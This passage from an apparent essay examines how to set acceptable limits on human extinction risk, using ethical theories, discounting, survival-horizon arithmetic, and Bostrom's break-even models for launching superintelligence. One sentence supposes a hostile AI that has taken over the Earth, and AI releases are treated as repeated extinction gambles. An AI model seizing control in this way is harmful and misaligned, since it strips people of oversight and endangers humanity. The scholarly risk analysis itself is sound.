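The American futurist Bruce Tonn based his limit on duties to later generations. *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) uses three such duties, which he named the Fairness, Unfinished Business and Maintaining Options criteria. All three gave an acceptable risk of extinction at or below 10⁻²⁰. The abstract includes neither the derivations nor the period that the figure covers. The calculations below, which are not Tonn's, only illustrate how duties like these could lead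 to such a number.

Fairness plausibly requires that people alive today not impose on later generations a risk they would refuse for themselves. Kent's calculation from nuclear waste uses a version of this principle. He starts from a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year and divides it by Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, which gives a limit of 10⁻²⁰ a year on the probability of extinction.

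The unfinished business criterion seems to measure harm by the projects that humanity would never complete. Tonn described one such project in *Distant futures and the environment* (2002), where he assumed that humans have a duty to keep Earth's life going even after the planet becomes uninhabitable. He thought that humans might be the only species intelligent enough to do this, and that evolution would be unlikely to produce a replacement if they died out. A 99% chance of surviving a billion years to finish the project would require a yearly risk of about 10⁻¹¹. A limit of 10⁻²⁰ a year is a billion times stricter, so this criterion would justify it only if success had to be nearly certain or the project took far longer.

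Maintaining options is the hardest criterion to put into numbers. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, describe it as leaving future generations free to explore their own paths through time and space. They attach no figure to it, and nobody can count the paths. Its advantage over a count of lives is that it also covers permanent disempowerment, which would close most of the paths even if it killed nobody. Tonn's list has since grown, and his book *Anticipation, sustainability, futures and human extinction* (2021) has a chapter on twelve perpetual obligations.

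The limit of 10⁻²⁰ has no stated time period, and the choice of period could change the yearly limit by many orders of magnitude. If 10⁻²⁰ is a yearly limit, it allows a total risk of 10⁻¹¹ over a billion years. If it covers the whole billion years, the yearly limit is 10⁻²⁹.

On any of these readings, natural risks alone already exceed the limit. Kent's lower figure for extinction by asteroid, 10⁻⁹ a year, is 10¹¹ times higher than 10⁻²⁰, and Ord's estimate for all natural causes is 10¹⁴ times higher. The limit can still apply to risks that people add, but stopping dangerous activities could not bring the total risk down to it.

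Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, propose six levels of action for a society that has exceeded its limit. Level I is doing nothing, and Level VI is an extreme war footing in which whole economies work on reducing the risk. They describe the risk over 1,000 years by a lower and an upper probability instead of a single estimate, and consider what to do from three perspectives, which they call no regrets, fairness and maintaining options.

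The range helps when a limit falls inside it. If experts put the risk somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, it might or might not exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000, and a government could sensibly begin with measures it would not regret if the lower figure proved right. A limit of 10⁻²⁰ is far below any credible lower probability, since Ord's estimate of natural risk alone comes to about 1 in 1,000 over 1,000 years. Such a limit would always call for action, so it could not help anyone choose between the levels. That choice would have to depend on what each level costs and how much risk it removes.

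### If nobody has a claim to be born

On a person-affecting view, extinction harms only the people alive at the time, so the limit is again the one in the top row of the table, 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one expected death. This view appeals to many people because it seems odd to pity someone for never having been conceived.

Parfit's best-known objection concerns choices that affect who is born. Suppose a country buries nuclear waste cheaply, and the waste kills people in 300 years. Under a safer energy policy, people would have met different partners and had different children, so the victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living, the cheap burial was not worse for them. Yet Britain's radiation board required that people at any time in the future be protected at least as well as people alive today, and few would object to that rule because the victims would not otherwise have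 existed.

Defenders can reply that killing someone who exists at the time is wrong even if that person would not have existed without the policy that led to the death, whereas extinction leaves no such victims among the generations who would never live. This distinction seems reasonable, but it departs from the simple idea that an act is bad only if it makes someone worse off.

Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. If future misery counts as bad and future happiness counts for nothing, extinction can seem like an improvement. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on his earlier argument that this asymmetry does not support an end to procreation.

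Contractualists reach a looser limit by different reasoning. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it could reasonably be rejected by someone. That person's grounds must be personal, such as a threat to their own life. In 2017 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four possible reasons why extinction is wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them. She concluded that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

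Scanlon's method also rules out adding up small complaints until they outweigh a large one. An extinction risk of 1 in a million a year gives each of 8.2 billion people the same small complaint, and together these weigh no more than a single complaint. A contractualist would therefore judge the risk much as HSE judges individual risk, which would put it at the boundary of HSE's "broadly acceptable" region.

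Some versions of contractualism are even more lenient towards extinction than towards ordinary hazards. If 8.2 billion people each ran a separate one in a million risk of death, about 8,200 would die, and contractualists who judge by outcomes would count a complaint for each death. If everyone instead shared a single one in a million risk of dying together, very probably no one would die and there would be no such complaint. Many readers will take this as a sign that contractualism is an incomplete account of why extinction matters. Scanlon might agree, since he meant his theory to cover what people owe to each other, not everything of value.

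Johann Frick, who also denies that possible people have a claim to be born, thinks that humanity is valuable in itself and that the right response to something valuable is to preserve it. For example, we try to save a dying language without feeling a duty to invent as many languages as possible. On this view, extinction is one enormous loss however many people would have lived, so a larger estimate of the future population doesn't justify a stricter limit. Setting a numerical limit would require knowing how much people ought to give up to preserve humanity, and the view offers little guidance on that.

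This approach also changes what counts as a catastrophe. Mogensen notes that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define humanity by likeness to people today, and so exclude radically alien descendants. Under Greaves's definition, by contrast, the arrival of such descendants would not be a loss if they kept our intelligence and capacity for well-being.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and Frick that nothing in either theory prevents possible people from having an "existential" claim, a claim to be brought into a life worth living. Even if they are right, the limit might hardly change, because an unborn person's complaint about missing a life is roughly as strong as a living person's complaint about losing one, and contractualists don't add complaints together. A limit like 10⁻¹⁶ requires both that the losses of people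 who are never born count and that losses add up across people.

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard considered a case in which humanity unanimously decides to die out. They argued that this would still wrong earlier generations, who gave up their lives and livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns replied that the argument depends on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of coming into existence.

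Even if we have duties to the dead, they cannot tighten a limit by much. Roughly 100 billion people have lived and died. If spoiling each one's sacrifice were as bad as a death today, which is surely an overestimate, the loss would be about 12 times the loss of everyone now alive. For the people in Bostrom's earthbound future, the factor is more than a million.

Some people doubt that the future would be good. Mogensen quotes Parfit's belief that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and notes that this is much weaker than "will". He also cites the philosopher Todd May, who takes seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because of the suffering people inflict on animals. Halving the expected value of future lives would only double the risk allowed by a limit based on them. If that value were negative, the impersonal view would provide no reason to prevent extinction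 beyond the deaths of those alive, and might favour extinction over survival.

Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes does not necessarily support a stricter limit on extinction risk, because a long, miserable future may seem worse than an early end. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has shown that a sufficiently risk-averse version of the argument from future generations would imply that we should hasten extinction.

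### Discounting the future

Economists usually count a benefit next year as worth a little less than the same benefit today. If lives are discounted this way, even a low rate removes most of the weight of future generations. Suppose 100 million people are born each year for a billion years, which gives Kent's total of 10¹⁷ lives. At a discount rate of 1% a year, those lives count as much as ten billion lives today. Adding them to the 8.2 billion people now alive makes the limit only about twice as strict. At 0.1% a year, it becomes about 13 times as strict.

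The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit argued against such rates in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). At 5% a year, one death today outweighs 39 billion deaths 500 years from now, and they saw no reason for the date alone to matter so much. They also rejected the usual justifications for discounting deaths. Money invested today grows, which is a reason to discount future costs in money, but a life doesn't earn interest. Later generations may be richer, so an extra pound would be worth less to them, but their deaths would be no less bad. If we owe more to our children than to strangers, that might justify spending more on our children, but not imposing a fatal risk on strangers.

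Cowen and Parfit accepted that distant events are often less certain, but thought we should discount them for that uncertainty rather than for time. In practice the two methods can look similar, because a constant yearly chance that some other disaster ends humanity first reduces the expected number of future lives in the same way as a discount rate. But if a regulator also discounted future lives because the activity under review might end humanity, the activity's own danger would become a reason to allow it.

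A better defence of discounting appeals to democracy. If living voters care less about people in 500 years, a government that ignored this preference would be imposing values most of its citizens don't share. Cowen and Parfit replied that whether a government should obey its voters is a separate question from whether the voters are right. That is true, but a regulator still has to decide whether to obey voters before it can set a limit.

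### Tiny probabilities and vast numbers

Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the danger of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with an enormous number of happy days. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. An argument in which the largest number always wins seems to have gone wrong, even if it is hard to say where.

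The same problem affects the lower rows of the table, but not the figures for Earth. Someone might be fairly confident that the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives and give only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance to Bostrom's figure of 10⁵². That chance would still add 10³² expected lives and determine the limit by itself.

One remedy is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything below 1 in 10,000, which would abolish most of HSE's framework. A much lower threshold, say 10⁻¹⁶, would avoid that, but small risks can add up to one above the threshold. The supernova evidence put the chance of a disaster at RHIC below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, so a regulator could ignore each collision. But the machine would make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, and their combined bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸, well above the threshold. A threshold therefore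 needs a rule about which risks to group together, and different groupings would give different answers.

The remedy, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid, is to cap the value of the future. If nothing could be more than 100 times as bad as losing everyone now alive, the limit for one expected death would be about 1.2 × 10⁻¹², whatever the future's size. The drawback is that trillions of extra good lives beyond the cap would count for almost nothing. Nobody has a convincing reason for choosing 100 instead of 10,000, although either cap would spare regulators from arguing about minds on computers.

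The objection from tiny probabilities is strongest when someone uses a vast future to demand large sacrifices for a minute reduction in risk, and weaker when they use it to argue against an activity whose benefits are small. A person can support cancelling a collider, and accept the loss of some physics, without agreeing that a tiny chance of saving a vast future justifies any sacrifice.

### Whose values set the number

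Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that one set of values dominates research on existential risk. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: that enhanced or digital successors could live better lives than ours, that morality requires the greatest possible total of well-being, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Ordinary people may not agree that preventing a birth is as bad as a death, and in the surveys that Cremer and Kemp cite, respondents' answers vary with the context and wording.

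Their criticism also applies to limits. They point out that the standard definitions of existential risk do not settle how probable a catastrophe must be before it counts, or how to weigh it against benefits. They also fear that astronomical stakes could justify extreme measures, and cite Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as an example. A simple calculation supports this fear. With 10¹⁶ future lives at Jones's $10 million each, cutting the risk of extinction by one in two billion would justify spending 40% of the world's yearly output, roughly the share of its own output that the United States spent on the Second World War at the wartime peak. Spending on that scale would fall under Tonn and Stiefel's Level VI.

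Part of Cremer and Kemp's critique does not apply to the lower estimates of future lives. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require no space travel, digital minds or enhanced humans, and Matheny's calculation assumes that humanity lasts no longer than *Homo erectus* did. Someone who rejects every technological hope that Cremer and Kemp describe could still accept a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Cremer and Kemp also concede that being unpopular does not make a moral view false, and that there is a strong case for many kinds of theory to treat extinction as a serious concern.

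However, even the modest figures rest on the premise that future lives add up, and Cremer and Kemp are right that many people would reject it. They recommend that the public deliberate about which risks are worth taking, with researchers supplying evidence. A defender of the impersonal view would reply that only living people could take part, even though the decision might prevent all future people from existing. If the living would receive most of the benefits of a risk, they have an interest in a looser limit.

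Cremer and Kemp also want scientists to study the probability of extinction separately from its ethics. That would help with estimates, since two people can agree on the chance of an asteroid impact while disagreeing about how much unborn generations matter. But it would not produce a limit, because evidence about asteroids or reactors cannot show whether a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ a year is too high.

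## Limits set by how long humanity should survive

Another way to set a limit is to choose how long humanity should have a good chance of surviving, then calculate the highest yearly risk that allows it. This requires only a period, called a survival horizon here, and a level of confidence, without counting future people or putting a price on their lives. The calculation for Tonn's project of preserving Earth's life used this method.

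### From a horizon to a yearly limit

At a constant hazard rate r, humanity's chance of lasting T years is (1 − r)^T, which is very close to e^(−rT) when r is small. Adding up the probabilities of surviving each future year gives the mean survival time:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r ≈ 1/r years.

The mean survival time overstates humanity's prospects because a few very long futures pull it up. Humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting that long, and a 50% chance of lasting at least 0.69/r years.

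We find the limit on a constant annual risk r by solving e^(−rT) = p, where T is the horizon in years and p is the survival probability. This gives r = −ln(p)/T. For an even chance of survival, r can be at most about 7 × 10⁻⁷ over a million years and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ over a billion.

| Yearly risk r | Mean survival (years) | Chance of lasting 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
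|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 37% | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 22,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 99% | 37% | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% | 1 in 22,000 |
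| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 99.99999% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |

If HSE's upper limit for the public, 10⁻⁴ a year, applied to extinction, humanity would survive 10,000 years on average. At the ends of Russell's range, humanity would have an even chance of surviving 69 million years (10⁻⁸ a year) or 690 million years (10⁻⁹ a year). Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year is far stricter than any rate in the table, and would leave a one in a million chance of extinction over a billion years.

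The limit on yearly risk depends on the required chance of survival as well as the time horizon. A 90% chance of surviving to a given date requires a yearly risk about 7 times lower than a 50% chance does, and a 99% chance requires one about 69 times lower.

Biology and astronomy offer several horizons, such as the 1.6 million years that Matheny took from *Homo erectus* or the billion years for which the Earth should stay habitable. Requiring a 50% chance of surviving that long limits the annual risk to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the first and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the second. These limits differ by a factor of around 600, much less than Bostrom's population figures do. But these facts establish only how long survival is typical or possible, and somebody still has to decide how long is enough. A horizon also creates an artificial cutoff, since extinction just before the chosen date counts as failure and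 extinction just after it counts as success.

### What 200,000 years of survival show

A limit derived from a horizon covers extinction from every cause, and natural disasters use up part of it before people add any risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated how much in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), based on the fact that humanity has survived all natural hazards so far. Adding up known hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, would have left out any that nobody has discovered.

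Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too, but the evidence is much weaker. Starting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

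Other evidence fits these bounds. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and a typical species in the human lineage lasted about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. They also considered whether the record is biased because only survivors can study it, and found little bias under assumptions they thought plausible. Volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with the bounds, because those of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years, which is nearly as often as the loosest bound allows for extinction itself. But our species survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, so eruptions of that size don't necessarily cause extinction.

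These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. Ord's best guess for all natural risks, about 1 in a million a year, is just below the tightest bound but above the limit of 7 × 10⁻⁷ a year for an even chance of surviving a million years. If he is right, a society that wanted that chance would have to reduce natural risks as well as avoid adding its own.

The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound.

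Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about even natural risks, because the people exposed have changed too much for us to assume the risk is constant. A solar storm like the one in 1859 would have done almost no harm for most of human history, but it could now damage power grids and satellites. A disease that once killed an isolated group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread around the world. Baum also counted seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an asteroid or meteor exploding in the air prompted some military reaction, and suggests that somebody could mistake such an explosion for a nuclear attack.

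Most of these examples threaten civilisation more directly than they threaten the species, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues bound the rate of extinction, and they accept that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse. Baum accepts that hazards nobody could survive must be rare, since our ancestors would otherwise have died out. His objection matters most if the horizon is for civilisation's survival. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and applying the one-in-ten standard to that period gives a loose bound of 1 in 4,300 a year. Even that bound assumes today's global civilisation is about as robust as earlier ones, which Baum doubts.

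### Hazards of one in six a century and one in a thousand a year

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes within about a century at one in six, far above the natural rate. He doesn't think it will stay that high, but a constant one in six per century would mean a yearly hazard of about 1 in 550 and a mean survival time of about 550 years. Humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 80 million chance of lasting 10,000 years.

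The best-known hazard rate in economics is about half as large. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and used it as a discount rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay, calculates that at a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years, and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years.

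This hazard happens to equal HSE's upper limit for a single worker, 1 in 1,000 a year. A worker who faced it for a 40-year career would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. Humanity would go on facing it long after 40 years, so a yearly limit that looks reasonable for one person can be disastrous for a species.

According to the essay, the figure for a century is plausible, but those for longer periods are much too pessimistic. One reason is that nobody knows the hazard rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought that Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. Suppose annual hazards of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then the average of 1 in 22,000 and 37%, or about 18%. A hazard halfway between the two, 0.055%, would give only 0.4%. Over long periods, the average depends almost entirely on the lower hazard, because humanity is very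 unlikely to survive under the higher one. Someone checking an uncertain risk against a survival horizon should therefore average the survival probabilities, not the hazard rates. But the 18% average obscures an even chance that the hazard is 0.1%, in which case humanity would almost certainly die out within 10,000 years.

### Taking the same risk repeatedly

One-time risks accumulate in the same way if people keep taking them. Häggström warns of this problem with accepting a 2% risk at each AI release. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98³⁵, or 49%. If companies together made ten a year, the hazard rate would be about 18% a year and the mean time to extinction about five years. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk from AI as a whole. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases within that limit would require a risk below about 1 in 1,700 per release.

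The calculation assumes that each release is an independent risk, but some risks depend on a single unknown fact. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Talbot Page, who wrote that for such risks "there is only one 'trial'". If there is a 2% chance that every system of a certain kind is deadly and a 98% chance that none is, the first release carries the whole 2% risk and the next 34 add none. The collider dispute had some of this structure, because if strange matter is unstable, repeating the collisions does not add to the danger.

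AI releases probably lie between these cases. Surviving one model is some evidence that similar models are safe, but weaker evidence that a more capable successor is. A regulator who wanted to meet a survival horizon could avoid this question by limiting the total risk of a programme of releases, but someone would still have to estimate that total.

### Does a dangerous world have less to lose?

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a lasting high risk of extinction makes cutting the risk now less valuable, not more, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

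He starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% a century, the future, including this century, is worth four centuries like ours on average. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. If the risk is 20%, halving it for this century alone adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. Surviving is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. At 2%, halving adds only one percentage point, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f centuries, so it can never be worth more than one.

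More optimistic assumptions help less than we might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2%. If value stays constant but we could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain at 20% would be only five-ninths of a century. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk could still be quite valuable, partly for the sake of people alive today, but he disputes the claim that it is astronomically valuable.

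The same arithmetic affects how much risk a new activity may add. Suppose its benefits are worth 1% of a century. With a constant background risk of 20% a century, humanity's expected future is five centuries, so the activity breaks even at a one-time risk of 0.2%. With a background risk of 0.1%, the expected future is 1,000 centuries, and the activity breaks even at one in 100,000. A society that already takes large risks would therefore have a looser limit. A dying patient can reasonably accept a dangerous operation for a similar reason, but the comparison is weaker when people cause the background risk themselves and could stop.

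Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find a similar effect on individuals and families. They model people who face both a yearly chance of their own death and a yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person discounts the future for both risks. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a family of constant size, discounts only for extinction, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. They conclude that people who recognise a higher extinction risk become more impatient and have less reason to invest in preventing it.

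### If the danger is temporary

These results change if the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. If the risk falls to a permanently low level after this period, humanity could have a very long future, which makes surviving now extremely valuable.

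Thorstad also put this into his model. The table below gives the value he finds, in centuries like ours, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, for one century.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

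The period of danger has to be short and followed by great safety. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily risk of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving, while the second will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left. The lowest risk in the table, 0.01% a century, equals Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, so reaching it would require human-made risks to become negligible.

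If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, surviving this century is worth about 8,000 centuries, compared with five if the danger is permanent. An activity whose benefits are worth 1% of a century would then break even at a one-time risk of about 1 in 800,000 instead of 1 in 500. Anyone who believes the danger is temporary should therefore want a much stricter limit on new risks now, even though they are more optimistic about the future.

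Thorstad doubts the reasons people usually give for this optimism. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad says that neither explains how greater wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. If countries united under a world government, for example, it would have only 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China. Settling other planets would guard against asteroids, but asteroids make up very little of the risk in Ord's estimate. Thorstad doesn't expect a few colonists on Mars to escape a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth, or an engineered disease that someone could carry there.

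*Space settlement and the time of perils*, another forum essay, replies that only a minority of settlements would have to survive, and that some might cut themselves off from communication or give up modern technology. But Thorstad's point is about the next few centuries, and many scattered settlements would probably take much longer to build.

The better reply is that we don't have to be confident that safety will come. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts a 5 to 10% chance on some development that secures humanity's long-term survival, such as a benign AI that controls the other dangers. Thorstad deliberately leaves that possibility out of his paper. If a 5% chance of safety corresponds to the 160 centuries in the table, and the risk otherwise stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 8 centuries, or about 80 times its value in the constant-risk model. When a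 commenter asked why 5%, and not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the value would fall to about 0.9 centuries, so much of the dispute depends on a probability that neither side can measure.

### Growth that makes people safer

Economic models describe one way the danger could pass. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the condition that humanity has a chance of avoiding a self-inflicted catastrophe forever only if the total area under the curve of the hazard rate over time is finite. The chance of lasting survival is then e^(−area). At a constant hazard the area grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If the hazard started at 1 in 550 a year and halved every century, the area would be about 0.26 and the chance of lasting survival 77%.

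Two societies could therefore have the same hazard rate today and very different prospects. Instead of setting a yearly limit, a society could limit the total area under its hazard-rate curve over time. An even chance of lasting survival allows an area of 0.69, and a 99% chance allows 0.01. People could use that allowance quickly or slowly, but whatever they used now would be unavailable to later generations.

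In their main model, better technology raises both possible consumption and the hazard. A planner can reduce the hazard by giving up some consumption, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society has little to spare and accepts new risks. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has a more valuable future to protect, so it spends more on safety. The hazard can therefore rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve when they discuss pollution.

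Under a version of their hazard formula, people can grow both richer and safer. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by the square of the share of possible consumption that people allow themselves. If technology quadruples and people cut this share from 100% to 40%, the hazard falls to 4 × 0.4² = 64% of its old level, while consumption rises to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 times its old level. Whether the planner would choose such a large cut depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people grow richer.

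Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth usually lowers the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and becomes rich enough to want safety sooner. Stopping technological progress would leave the hazard constant, which makes a catastrophe inevitable. A regulator who blocks every activity above a yearly risk limit might therefore lengthen the dangerous period and increase the total risk.

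That conclusion has important exceptions. If each new technology is a one-off experiment with its own risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't make them safer, and stopping early avoids the risk from later ones. Speeding up dangerous technologies but not the ones that protect against them can also increase the total risk. Limits on particular activities can change the balance between the two.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model because it made consumption the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction blame technology. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers that criticism. But Thorstad also objected that the earlier model relied on a planner who chose the best policy. Safety benefits the whole world, and even the largest countries bear only a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe,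 so each has a reason to leave safety to the others.

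## Weighing the risk against benefits to people now alive

Limits based on a survival horizon don't account for the benefits of taking a risk. Häggström describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But for someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death shortens expected life by about five months, so the example shows only that five minutes is far too small a reward. The strongest case for tolerating a substantial one-time risk is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might add decades or centuries to the lives of people now alive.

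### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the risk against the benefits by counting only the interests of people now alive, although his earlier work counted 10¹⁶ future lives or more. He starts from the danger of not building the technology. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

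In his simplest model, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. He supposes that a superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

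(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be 98.6%. If the AI added only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, the break-even risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

In this model, a safe superintelligence is certain to deliver the 1,400 years. If the chance were only 10%, and people otherwise kept their 40 years, the average after a safe launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. With a 1% chance, the break-even risk would be 25%.

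Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable. One of his tables is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". But when a commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* read the model that way, he replied that this would risk being "highly misleading". Under its assumptions, the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%. Bostrom also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as correct all things considered, though it might be one part of a more complicated view.

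Much smaller risks need much smaller rewards. The 2% risk from AI that Scott Aaronson would accept, his "Faust parameter", is fairly easy to defend in these terms. A 2% risk shortens the average person's expected life by about ten months, so a technology that added a year to everyone's life would more than make up for that. It also amounts to 164 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide from all causes in 2.6 years. Someone who thinks AI would prevent most deaths might therefore take the risk to get it three years sooner. Aaronson's 2023 post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* defines the parameter by a different reward, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Both arguments apply to a single gamble, not to a 2% risk that companies take again with each new model.

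### What a delay costs and what it buys

A choice between launching now and never launching is too crude, because safety research might lower the risk while people wait. Bostrom's next model weighs that gain against the deaths in the meantime. People die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400 after it, while safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate r. Each year of delay costs some people their chance of a very long life and improves the odds for everyone else. The two effects balance when the remaining risk has fallen to

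P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The threshold P follows from Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, and it works as a tolerability criterion. People now alive do better to wait while the risk is above P and to launch once it falls below P. To discount future years of life, we add the discount rate to the denominator.

| How much safety work cuts the risk each year | 1,400 years of life after launch | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 60 years of life after launch | 60 years, discounted at 3% |
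|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | 44% | 33% | 15% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 24% | 13% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The 97% figure therefore applies only if waiting achieves nothing. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The best delay is 9.4 years, or 11.3 years with a 3% discount rate. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months, or 2.6 years with discounting. Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow, because the main reason to launch at a high risk is a benefit centuries away. But it can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, since impatient people want the improvement soon.

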